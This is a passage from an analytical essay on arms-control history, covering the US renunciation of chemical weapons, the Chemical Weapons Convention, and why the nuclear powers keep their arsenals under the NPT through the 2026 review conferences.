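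Officials also never settled how much gas the United States needed for retaliation. At the October 1969 meeting, they asked for a definition of an adequate retaliatory capability, according to the State Department's list of documents. The National Security Council's *United States Chemical Weapons Posture* (1974) reported that nobody at a higher level had supplied one.

### Old stocks and new shells

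The United States stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969 and relied on its existing stock. That stock held 30,000 tons of agent (the poison itself, without its shell or bomb), including roughly 13,000 tons of mustard that Laird's office already wanted to get rid of. By 1974 the total had fallen to 22,400 tons, which on paper was still more than the 18,000 to 20,000 tons the Joint Chiefs had estimated they needed.

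In practice, much of the stockpile was no use at short notice. About half was in bulk storage, and the army could not have loaded it into munitions in time. About a third of the filled munitions contained mustard, which is less effective than nerve agent. The United States kept 440 tons in West Germany, all at one site, and the council's staff doubted that this would support local operations for even a week. Bringing more from America would have taken about 14 days.

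In 1974 the American staff did not know how much gas the Soviet Union had or where it was, but they knew that Soviet troops were better equipped and trained to operate in contaminated areas. Twenty years later General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put Russia's stockpile at 40,000 tons, according to the Deseret News' *Top Spies, Soldiers Want Chemical Arms Ban OK'd*.

The army's solution to its ageing stock was the binary munition, which keeps two relatively safe chemicals apart until they mix on the way to the target and form nerve agent. The agent was the same as before, so binaries would not have been deadlier. Their main attraction was that people might accept them, because the army could make, store and move them without special hazards. Planners hoped this would reassure Congress and perhaps allow larger stocks in Europe.

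It did not calm Congress. On 7 August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 186 to strike out $5.8 million for a binary factory. The administration was divided too. The Joint Chiefs wanted binaries, and the plan at the time was to produce about 7,600 tons for $333 million. The State Department preferred to keep the old stock and stop production. A memorandum to Kissinger from Deputy Secretary of State Rush, *A Proposed Initiative on Chemical Weapons Limitations*, had even proposed that the United States unilaterally renounce production, including of binaries, and then seek a treaty. The Pentagon's civilian leaders, then under Schlesinger, wanted to keep the old stock for the time being and continue research on binaries.

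The 1974 paper also included an option to give up gas altogether. Within 10 to 15 years, the United States would rely on conventional and nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack, and on much better protective equipment to survive one. The staff listed serious drawbacks. The Soviet Union might be more tempted to use gas, and the United States would probably have to reply with tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. But the staff added that the United States might have to do so anyway, because its chemical forces and protective equipment were in such poor condition. The military expected to need until the mid-1980s, and at least $560 million, to protect its troops adequately.

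Another difficulty was that none of the European allies had chemical weapons of its own, except possibly France, and the staff thought public opinion and tight budgets would keep it that way. The Pentagon acknowledged that a chemical capability held only by the United States would be inadequate against the Warsaw Pact. The staff also expected allied governments and voters to strongly oppose any increase in American stocks on their soil, even though the weapons were meant to help defend Western Europe.

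The Reagan administration revived the binary programme in the 1980s. The programme's supporters argued that the old arsenal was decaying, that the Soviet lead was growing, and that new weapons would help in negotiating a ban. The Association of the United States Army, which lobbies for the service, complained in *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* (1986) that 17 years without production had brought a verifiable ban no closer. It argued that the Soviet Union would have no reason to give up its advantage until the United States had a credible stockpile to trade.

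Congress passed a law in 1985 that required the Pentagon to destroy its entire existing stockpile. The military accepted this because it expected replacements. That October, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (1989), the Joint Chiefs set a requirement for binary weapons sufficient for 30 days of global war. By 1989 they wanted 8,238 tons, in three kinds of weapon:

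| Binary weapon | Cost of each | Position in November 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 155 mm artillery shell | $852 | In production |
| Rocket warhead | $21,000 | In development |
| Bigeye aircraft bomb | $65,000 | Awaiting more tests |

Buying all three would have cost about $2.7 billion more. Commanders considered the Bigeye bomb the most important, because aircraft could drop it deep behind enemy lines. Congress had twice refused to fund its production and demanded more testing instead. The Pentagon's planners ended their report by wondering whether they could ever get an air-delivered weapon.

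Opponents of binary chemical weapons attacked them on several grounds. *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword*, a June 1990 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, cited "no practical military value", rejection by the European allies and moral repugnance. These objections are hard to separate in practice, because a shell that the army cannot store near the front is less useful in a war there, whatever the reason for keeping it away. Political opposition therefore lowered the military value of gas as well as making it harder to keep.

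### From Bush's offer to renunciation

Separate talks on a chemical ban had begun in Geneva in 1971. The Soviet Union said it wanted a ban but proposed that each country rely mainly on its own intelligence to detect cheating, which the United States would not accept. In 1984 Reagan decided to propose "anywhere-anytime" inspections of military and government-controlled sites, according to a directive in the Reagan Library. The talks then made enough progress that *United States National Strategy and Defense Policy Objectives After Chemical Disarmament*, by two US Army officers (Harrison and Roberts, 1989), examined what the country should do after it gave up its chemical weapons.

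In 1989, Bush offered to cut the US stockpile to 5,000 tons, about a fifth of its size, if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same level. The United States would cut further to 500 tons within eight years of a treaty taking effect, provided the Soviet Union had joined. It would destroy the last 500 only after every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined as well. Until then, it would have kept a small reserve while members that had never owned chemical weapons had none, a temporary version of the inequality in the nuclear treaty.

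When the president asked what these cuts would mean for strategy, the Department of Defense answered in *Implications for Change in Chemical Warfare Deterrence Strategy* (1989), dated 3 November. The surviving text includes objections from the State Department. The planners wrote that most of the old stock was no longer militarily useful, but they argued that with 5,000 tons of modern binaries, chemical weapons would remain "a decisive weapon". With 500 tons, they thought, the United States could not deter a Soviet gas attack in Europe, though it might deter one by a weaker country. They considered the risk of going that low unacceptable without stronger defences, better intelligence, factories ready to resume production and plans for deploying the remaining weapons quickly.

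The planners also said that, without gas, the government would have to rely more on the threat of nuclear or massive conventional retaliation, and that it should announce this. They added that the shift would require no changes to nuclear or conventional forces, so the United States already had substitutes for gas.

State Department officials thought the planners had overrated gas. They objected to the repeated claim that only chemical weapons could deter chemical weapons, and they considered conventional retaliation a more credible threat. They wanted to drop the idea of idle factories, since production would start too late to help. They also complained that the paper ignored how a treaty would change the threat, since the United States would not need to deter the same danger if the Soviet Union also had to disarm. When the planners cited the Joint Chiefs' requests, the officials replied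 that this was appropriate as history, but that the president's objectives were "the guiding principle".

On 1 June 1990, Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their arsenals by about 80 percent, with inspectors from each side watching the other's weapons being destroyed, as *Superpowers to Destroy Chemical Weapons*, an account on the History channel's website, describes. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, prepared to halt all production as soon as the agreement became binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* reported that he also withdrew a request for $140 million for binary shells and bombs and limited the rocket warhead to research. (The agreement itself fared badly. In 1997 Weinberger complained that Russia had announced it would no longer be bound by it.)

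Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s, but it did not use it against the American-led coalition in the Gulf War in early 1991. Schlesinger attributed this to a letter in which Bush reminded Saddam Hussein that the United States had nuclear weapons, and to a warning by Secretary of State James Baker that Americans would demand vengeance. One war cannot prove that these threats worked, and the United States still had chemical weapons at the time. But neither warning, as Schlesinger described them, relied on chemical retaliation.

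On 13 May 1991 Bush dropped the conditions in his earlier offer. In *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991), he promised that once the convention took effect the United States would not use chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", and that it would destroy all its stocks within ten years, with no 500-ton reserve. Negotiators finished the text in August 1992, and 130 countries signed it in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to a US Army War College monograph by Vogel.

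### Did the value fall before the treaty?

Chemical weapons did lose some of their military value. In the early 1970s the Joint Chiefs put their requirement for gas at 18,000 to 20,000 tons, and by 1989 it was less than half that. The figures are not strictly comparable, because planners had first wanted enough gas for sustained chemical operations and later wanted only enough to make the enemy quickly stop using it. But that change in doctrine meant they expected gas to do less. The United States also made no gas for most of two decades, and during that time it improved its protective equipment and conventional weapons. More accurate bombs and missiles could hit many of the airfields and depots that planners had once wanted to contaminate.

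Chemical weapons still had some military value when the president decided to cut the stockpile. The 1989 papers show that the military still wanted thousands of tons of new gas and was revising its doctrine because of his decision. By the 1990s the Pentagon had no use for gas, so anyone who relied only on statements from that decade would wrongly conclude that the loss of value came first.

The State Department's objection helps explain how a treaty could have this effect. The United States had renounced first use, so it kept gas almost entirely to deter or answer gas attacks. Erath (2023), in *Good News on Chemical Weapons*, likewise writes that the country held chemical weapons because potential adversaries had them, and had no plan to use its own. A weapon kept for this reason loses most of its purpose if the rival gives it up too. The treaty could therefore make gas much less useful,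 even while it still had military value, by removing the Soviet stockpile, provided that the Soviet Union complied or that the United States could cope if it did not.

The end of the Cold War also weakened the case for keeping chemical weapons. The Berlin Wall opened six days after the date on the Pentagon's paper, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991. The war in Germany for which planners had calculated their tonnages became very unlikely. American officials now worried more about poorer countries having gas, and the United States had overwhelming conventional forces against those countries. Bush's statement in 1991 began with the danger from "unscrupulous regimes". A ban that applied equally to all states now clearly benefited Washington, because weak states had more use for gas than strong ones.

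This makes the chemical ban harder to square with the strong form of the claim than the biological one. The Joint Chiefs barely defended biological weapons in 1969, but Pentagon planners called chemical weapons decisive in 1989, and the president went ahead with the ban anyway. It is still not a clear counterexample, because the same planners accepted that existing forces could do the job, though they disputed how safe it would be to rely on them. The fairest reading is probably that chemical weapons had lost enough of their value by the late 1980s for civilian leaders to negotiate them away, and that the resulting agreement and the collapse of the Soviet threat removed most of the value that remained.

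There is much less evidence about Soviet reasons. The Soviet Union had been calling for a ban since the early 1970s while keeping a very large arsenal, and it agreed to deep cuts in 1990, when the United States had only one binary weapon in production. This is compatible with the army association's argument about bargaining, but Gorbachev was also cutting other forces at the time.

### The military in the Senate debate

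The United States still had to ratify the convention, and the 1997 Senate debate gave former officials a chance to defend gas in public. Schlesinger, Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, all former Secretaries of Defense, testified against the treaty on 8 April, and Schlesinger read a letter from Cheney opposing it. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, said that more than 50 generals, admirals and former senior officials agreed with them.

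Few of their arguments were about how useful gas was. Cheney, who had stopped production in 1990, wrote that chemical programmes were too easy to hide and that the governments of most concern would cheat. Rumsfeld said he would support a global, verifiable treaty that eliminated chemical weapons in the countries most likely to use them. General William Odom, a former director of the National Security Agency, made a similar case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 April. He had at first thought the treaty fairly harmless but turned against it after studying how inspections would work.

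Weinberger came closest to defending gas itself. He argued that the ability to retaliate had protected American troops in the Second World War and the Gulf, and that the few countries outside the treaty would be less afraid to attack if the United States gave up that ability. The Heritage Foundation likewise warned that outlaw states would gain a military advantage over countries that had disarmed.

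Schlesinger's testimony partly undermines this. He agreed that only the threat of retaliation protects soldiers from gas, but he said American retaliation already had "great credibility", citing the nuclear warning to Iraq. He worried more about countries that would give up retaliation in kind without having America's other means of responding. That is a good reason to think the ban was less of a military loss for the United States than for some other signatories.

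Serving commanders wanted the treaty. In the Congressional Record for that April, a senator stated that it had the support of the Joint Chiefs, their former chairman Colin Powell, and Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf. Clinton (1997) cited a letter in favour from Powell, Schwarzkopf, two other former chairmen and more than a dozen other retired generals and admirals. The Los Angeles Times' *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact* noted that, unlike in most earlier arms control debates, the Pentagon was not claiming to have any use for the weapons. The 1985 law already required it to destroy the old stockpile by 2004, and it had abandoned the replacements in 1991. Rejecting the treaty would have left the United States free to build new chemical weapons, but its commanders were no longer asking for them.

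This also made cheating less alarming, even though nobody claimed that inspectors would catch every small violation. Richard Perle, a critic of the treaty, had testified that possessing lethal chemicals "is not by itself" enough to give a state a military capability, according to another passage in the Congressional Record. Shalikashvili thought a single ton might have a political impact, especially if terrorists used it on unprotected people, but neither man was describing a quantity that would defeat a modern army in protective suits.

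The Joint Chiefs put more effort into keeping tear gas, which the military expected to use to control crowds and rescue pilots, than into keeping lethal gases. Schlesinger recalled that the chiefs had pressed Bush to insist that the treaty would not ban agents like tear gas. The Clinton administration was less definite about this, and Clinton announced a compromise with senators only a week before the vote.

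The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997), and it took effect five days later. Shalikashvili had told senators in 1994 that the United States could easily destroy its stockpile in the ten years the treaty allowed. According to Erath, the country eliminated the last of its chemical weapons on 7 July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect.

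## Why did the nuclear powers keep their weapons?

When Pentagon planners had to work out in 1989 how the United States would manage without chemical weapons, they could rely on nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces instead. Governments that have nuclear weapons believe nothing can replace them in this way. That belief largely explains why the five recognized nuclear powers accepted bans on chemical and biological weapons that apply equally to all countries, but refused such a ban on nuclear weapons.

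### What nuclear weapons do that others cannot

Nuclear weapons destroy quickly and with near certainty. Panofsky estimated that a one-megaton warhead, equivalent to a million tons of TNT, would leave little standing or alive within five miles if it exploded above a large city. Air forces burned down whole cities with ordinary bombs in the Second World War, but they needed hundreds of aircraft and usually had to wear down the enemy's defences first. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons let a state devastate the enemy's country without first winning the war, so even a government that was losing could threaten to do it.

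Defences do little to change this. An attacker can add decoys, fire more missiles or deliver the weapon another way, such as by hiding a bomb on a ship in harbour. Panofsky thought these measures would almost always cost less than the defence they defeated. Interceptors have improved since he wrote in 1998, but a large Russian attack would overwhelm the US ground-based system in Alaska and California, which was built to stop a few missiles from a country like North Korea.

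A deterrent also has to survive a surprise attack. If each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, both would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin warned about such vulnerable weapons in 1961. *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010) explains that experts later worried about missiles in fixed silos for this reason and considered bombers and submarines safer because they are harder to hit. All five nuclear-weapon states now have submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and Britain relies on them entirely.

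Finally, a nuclear power can protect other countries. The United States promised to defend Japan, South Korea, Australia and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In Europe, this made up for the larger Soviet army, which NATO governments did not want to pay to match. When Russia's conventional forces were decaying in the 1990s, it likewise relied on nuclear weapons to compensate, and withdrew the Soviet promise never to use them first.

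A hidden nuclear warhead becomes more valuable as other countries disarm, whereas gas becomes less useful. American gas lost most of its purpose once the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own, and a country that secretly kept a few tons could not have defeated a modern army with it. But a state that hid a dozen nuclear warheads after everyone else had disarmed could threaten a dozen cities, and nobody could reply in kind. So even the United States, which would have the strongest conventional forces in a world without nuclear weapons, has reason to be wary of a ban that applies to every country.

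The great powers have twice seriously discussed a total ban on nuclear weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building a bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first. In 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons at a summit in Reykjavik, but they could not agree on limits to American missile defence research. These episodes suggest that leaders will sometimes consider giving up a weapon they value, but both times the talks failed over what would protect each side if the other cheated or kept an advantage.

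The great powers have been much more willing to shrink their nuclear arsenals than to give them up. By Panofsky's figures, the world had about 60,000 warheads at the Cold War peak and roughly half as many in 1998. It now has a little over 12,000, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reposted UN report. In 1991 the United States withdrew its nuclear artillery shells and most of its other short-range nuclear weapons, whose targets it could increasingly hit with accurate conventional weapons. Governments gave up about four-fifths of their warheads but kept the ability to destroy an enemy's cities, which is what we would expect if they were discarding the weapons they could do without.

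### The bargain behind the nuclear treaty

Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, and many more could have built them. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Each new nuclear power would weaken the advantage of the existing ones and might draw its allies into a nuclear war. McCauley and Payne report that Kennedy's administration came close to ordering strikes on China's nuclear facilities in 1963. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

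The United States and the Soviet Union therefore shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither would disarm, and they could not easily make Britain, France or China disarm. The NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 allowed all five, which already had nuclear weapons, to keep them. Legal status did not depend on a country's need for protection, so India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962, had no right to a bomb under the treaty. France and China did not join until 1992, even though the treaty would have let them keep their weapons.

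Other countries had several reasons to accept these terms. Each one that gave up the bomb gained if its neighbours did the same. Brazil and Argentina, for example, were suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes for years before both joined in the 1990s. Countries that accepted the terms also got help with civilian nuclear energy and, in Article VI, a promise of disarmament talks. The treaty initially ran for only 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it.

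For some countries, the most valuable benefit was American protection, which was not in the treaty. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons and powerful enemies to deter, and this protection gave them much of what their own bombs would have provided. Nobody made a comparable offer in 1925, when countries without gas refused to let others keep it. Countries outside the alliances got less. The United States promised in 1978, and again in 1995, not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members without them, with exceptions such as when a member attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. Many states also set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons, which covered nearly half the globe by 1998.

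The promise of disarmament was the weakest part of the bargain, because the other members could not enforce it. They had some leverage in 1995, when the NPT's first 25 years were up, and they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for a list of disarmament principles and a promise of a treaty against nuclear tests. Many of them have since insisted that the extension did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), that point was in the first draft of the 2026 conference's final document but was gone by the fourth.

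### Did the bomb make the other two bans safe?

A nuclear power can answer a chemical or biological attack without owning either weapon. This suggests that the chemical and biological bans, which apply equally to all members, depended on the unequal nuclear one, since the great powers gave up two weapons of mass destruction while keeping a third that could serve the same purpose. American officials reasoned along these lines in 1969, when they judged biological weapons redundant, and again when they prepared to give up chemical weapons. Britain also fits this pattern, since it decided to abandon its offensive chemical weapons in 1956, four years after its first nuclear test, although saving money was also a motive.

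The Soviet Union fits this pattern less well. It built the world's largest chemical arsenal and a huge secret biological weapons programme, even though it had the second-largest nuclear arsenal and later the largest. A state with nuclear weapons can evidently do without chemical and biological ones, but it may still want them.

There is also some doubt about how well nuclear threats deter chemical and biological attacks. The usual evidence that they work is that Iraq did not use chemical weapons in 1991, after Secretary of State Baker's warning. Some Israeli officials likewise credited their country's presumed nuclear arsenal for the absence of chemical warheads on the Iraqi missiles that hit Israel. But Panofsky points out that Baker's warning also covered setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and Iraq burned hundreds of them anyway. Either Saddam Hussein did not believe the nuclear part of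 the threat, or he believed it applied only to some of the things Baker had listed. Fear of an invasion that would overthrow him may explain just as well why he did not use gas.

American policy has been unclear about whether the United States would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In February 1998 Robert Bell, an official on the National Security Council staff, listed the cases in which the United States might use nuclear weapons first. He did not include a chemical or biological attack by a non-nuclear country that was complying with the NPT, although other officials had spoken of using "all possible means". In 2010 the Obama administration said it would not answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, but it reserved the right to revise this policy if biological weapons became more dangerous. It made no such reservation about chemical weapons, presumably because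 it was confident that conventional forces could deal with them.

Panofsky wanted to drop the nuclear threat altogether. He thought gas and germs had too little military value to require a nuclear answer from a country with America's conventional strength. He also thought the threat did harm, because it raised gas and germs to the status of "poor man's nuclear weapons" and gave other countries a reason to want the bomb. His argument seems right for the United States facing Iraq. It is less convincing for Western Europe in the 1970s, where NATO doubted that it could win a conventional war, let alone one in which only the Soviet side had gas.

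Most countries joined the chemical and biological bans without having nuclear weapons. Only seven of the 193 parties to the chemical convention have them. Many of the others had no chemical weapons to give up, and some had a nuclear-armed ally, but enough had neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally to show that countries can join without a nuclear deterrent. Nuclear weapons probably made the decision much easier for the great powers, which had large stocks to give up and dangerous enemies.

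### Why may poorer states not deter with germs?

If the five may keep nuclear weapons because deterrence prevents war, a poorer country could ask why it may not deter its enemies with a mass-casualty weapon it can afford. McCauley and Payne cite an estimate that a small laboratory for producing anthrax would cost about $220,000 to set up, while a nuclear weapons programme costs billions. The smaller figure leaves out the sprayers, tests and trained crews needed to turn anthrax into a usable weapon. One reason Nixon's advisers had for giving up biological weapons was to avoid a race in a weapon that weaker, hostile states could easily build.

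The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that germ weapons could work as a deterrent. She agreed with most other analysts that they are poorly suited to the battlefield, but she argued that deterrence requires less of a weapon than fighting does. An attacker need only fear that retaliation might succeed, and a successful germ attack could be so destructive that even a small chance of one should protect a country's vital interests. She thought that if germ weapons spread, they might change relations between states as deeply as nuclear weapons had changed relations between the great powers.

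Suppose a government is thinking of invading a neighbour and believes there is a 10% chance that the neighbour's biological weapons would kill 500,000 of the invader's people. The expected loss is 50,000 deaths (0.1 × 500,000), close to the number of Americans who died in the Vietnam War. Few invasions are worth that to the invader. Nuclear deterrence also works without certainty, since nobody can be sure that an American president would risk New York to save Berlin.

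But the invader needs evidence to arrive at an estimate of one in ten, and germ weapons make any such estimate difficult. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist on biological weapons, rejects the comparison with the bomb. He argues in *Pathogens as Weapons* that germs are poor deterrents because their effects are uncertain, defences against them are available and they require secrecy. A nuclear power can parade its missiles, and the enemy still cannot stop them. A country that announced which germ it had would help its enemy prepare a vaccine. If it kept quiet, the enemy might not know that there was anything to fear. Iraq hid its germ programme so well that, according to McCauley and Payne, outsiders did not discover it until inspectors arrived after the 1991 war. Suspicion alone might deter a cautious enemy, but a country could not safely rely on it for its survival.

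Another problem is that germ weapons suit surprise attacks. In 1969 Kissinger considered them too unpredictable for retaliation and most valuable in a first strike. They also leave few signs of who made or released them. Other countries will therefore struggle to believe that a germ arsenal is only for defence, and they may attack it before it is ready. By Schelling and Halperin's reasoning, arms control should first remove weapons that invite such attacks.

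McCauley and Payne use that reasoning to criticise the present arrangement for biological weapons. They argue that deterrence reinforces the taboo on using nuclear weapons, because anyone who broke it would have to expect retaliation. The taboo on biological weapons is much less well supported, since the victim might never identify the attacker and the convention does little to check what countries can make. They want inspections, so that states have less to fear from each other's laboratories, and do not conclude that poor states should be free to use biological weapons as a deterrent. They also object to the American habit of condemning suspected weapons in hostile countries while overlooking them in friendly ones such as Israel.

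These are good reasons to ban germ weapons, but they do not justify the five in keeping nuclear ones. A nuclear deterrent is more reliable than a germ deterrent, and thieves or terrorists would find it harder to copy. But a poor country with a dangerous neighbour could accept all of that and still want the more reliable weapon, which the NPT also forbids it to have. Every additional nuclear power probably does increase the risk of war or accident, as defenders of the treaty usually reply, but the existing arsenals create the same risks on a larger scale. The inequality seems to exist because the five had the bomb first and nobody could take it away from them. Several Arab governments have tied their position on chemical weapons to Israel's nuclear weapons.

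### Are nuclear weapons overrated?

Some critics deny that nuclear weapons are as useful as their owners believe. The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that they were not needed to prevent a third world war. In his view, the victors of 1945 were mostly content with what they had, Soviet leaders preferred revolution and subversion to invading Western Europe, and everyone remembered how destructive the last war had been, even without a nuclear exchange. He compares nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is more frightening, but people who are reasonably happy with life will not make either.

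Ward Wilson, an independent scholar, re-examined Japan's surrender, the original evidence for the bomb's power. American bombers attacked 68 Japanese cities in the summer of 1945, and many of the conventional raids did damage on a similar scale to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Japan's Supreme War Council did not meet to discuss surrender until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the Soviet Union had entered the war. Wilson concluded that the Soviet attack made Japan's leaders surrender, and that blaming a miraculous new weapon was a convenient way to explain defeat. He also listed cases where nuclear weapons failed to deter an attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it was widely believed to have the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

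Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered. The emperor mentioned the "new and most cruel bomb" in his surrender broadcast but cited the Soviet entry into the war in a later message to his troops. Even if Wilson is right, two small bombs in 1945 are a limited guide to what thousands of much larger ones might do. His later cases are better evidence, but they concern attacks on occupied or distant territory, and no nuclear-armed country has faced a full-scale invasion aimed at conquering its homeland. Mueller's argument is harder to assess, because we can't rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. Those who credit the bomb with keeping the peace face the same problem, as Panofsky pointed out, because it is always difficult to explain why something did not happen.

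The war in Ukraine has given both sides new arguments. Erath judged that Russia was losing in 2023 despite having the world's largest nuclear arsenal, including thousands of short-range weapons. Russia was willing to kill civilians and damage the environment, yet it had found no use for its nuclear weapons. He concluded that there were almost no realistic situations in which nuclear weapons would help on a battlefield, and fewer every year as conventional weapons improved. Russia's arsenal also did not keep a non-nuclear enemy off its territory. Ukraine has since struck deep inside Russia and sent troops across the border in 2024.

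But Erath also saw that Ukraine's supporters weighed every decision about aid against the risk of nuclear war. NATO sent weapons but not armies. If fear of escalation was a large part of the reason, Russia's nuclear weapons helped keep the most powerful alliance in the world out of the war, which is worth more to Russia than anything those weapons could have done at the front. So nuclear weapons may be nearly useless for fighting but still very useful for limiting what other great powers dare to do.

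The claim about equal bans depends more on what governments believe about the usefulness of nuclear weapons than on whether Mueller and Wilson are right. If nuclear-armed governments privately agreed with them and kept the weapons out of habit or for prestige, the utility explanation would be much weaker. There is little sign of this. The nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals at great expense and still build their war plans around them.

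### The states behind the prohibition treaty

In opposing deterrence, the states that wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 were more concerned with what the bomb might do to everyone else than with whether it helps its owners. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. According to Kawasaki's Japanese newsletter article *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026), 122 countries approved the text in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021.

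Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who chaired the treaty's 2026 review conference, told delegates that it "defies credibility" to suppose states can keep nuclear weapons for ever and never use them. Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, but even a small risk adds up over time. If it were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1 percent a year, it would be almost 10 percent. A nuclear war would bring fallout, famine and economic collapse even to people in countries that never chose to rely on deterrence.

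This is a strong argument for getting rid of all nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for any one country to give up its own, because that country would still face danger from the others and would lose whatever protection its weapons gave it. The treaty's supporters hope to give countries more reason to disarm by making nuclear weapons shameful, as others did with gas.

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join it. They argued that it ignored the threats that made deterrence necessary and did nothing about North Korea's weapons. In their view, nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. In January 2022 all five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and that their weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. Seven weeks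 later, Russia invaded Ukraine and used nuclear threats to discourage others from interfering. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that several Western European governments at the conference again defended both deterrence and the American nuclear weapons stationed on allied territory as consistent with the NPT.

The five nuclear powers reasonably argue that disarming alone would be dangerous. Neither their claim that nuclear weapons kept the peace nor Mueller's claim that it would have held anyway can be proved. The five's argument would also support nuclear weapons for countries they don't want to have them, since South Korea or Iran could say just as truthfully that it faces threats.

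### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government completed six bombs between the late 1970s and 1989. At the time, Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in Angola, near South African forces, and South Africa's racial policies had left it without dependable allies. The government planned to reveal the bombs in stages if the country was in serious danger, not to use them in battle. It would first hint that it had them, then tell Western governments privately, and finally carry out a test, hoping the West would step in to prevent a nuclear war.

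By 1989 most of the reasons for this plan were disappearing. Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola, neighbouring Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. The bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with the rest of the world. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 as a non-nuclear state, the only status open to it. He revealed the bombs to parliament in 1993, after engineers had taken them apart. Many people suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the black majority government that was likely to follow.

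South Africa's decision supports the utility explanation, although the last motive concerned who would control the weapons more than what they could do. The weapons had looked useful when the government began building them, but by 1990 they looked like a burden because the country's enemies and hopes had changed. But South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and by disarming it gave up little security and gained a good deal of acceptance. The United States, Russia and China still have to deter one another.

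### The nuclear order in 2026

The bargain between the five recognized nuclear powers and the other NPT members is in poor condition. The immediate cause of the NPT conference's failure in May was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation insisted on it, while Iran refused to be singled out and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites had been cut. Because those sites were under international inspection, countries that rely on NPT membership for safety may now doubt that it protects them. However, the inspecting agency had also found Iran in breach of its obligations.

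At the same conference, the five quarrelled about each other's arsenals but still worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The fourth draft omitted the first draft's passages on renouncing first use and its criticism of larger and more modern arsenals. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five afterwards that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the treaty if the five neglected theirs.

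New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving long-range nuclear weapons without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The treaty took effect in 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, though without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered by the deadline. President Donald Trump called for a better treaty instead. China has never accepted limits on its long-range nuclear weapons, and it told the NPT conference that it had no interest in the multilateral talks Washington was proposing.

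The prohibition treaty held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then it had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did the countries under American nuclear protection, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

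Even sympathetic observers doubt that an equal ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined will bring about disarmament by itself. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference, said the treaty had strengthened the norm against nuclear threats but had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers. It urged members to start with smaller demands, such as a freeze on the size of the major arsenals and new talks between Washington and Moscow.

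## Do the bans hold where the weapons are still useful?

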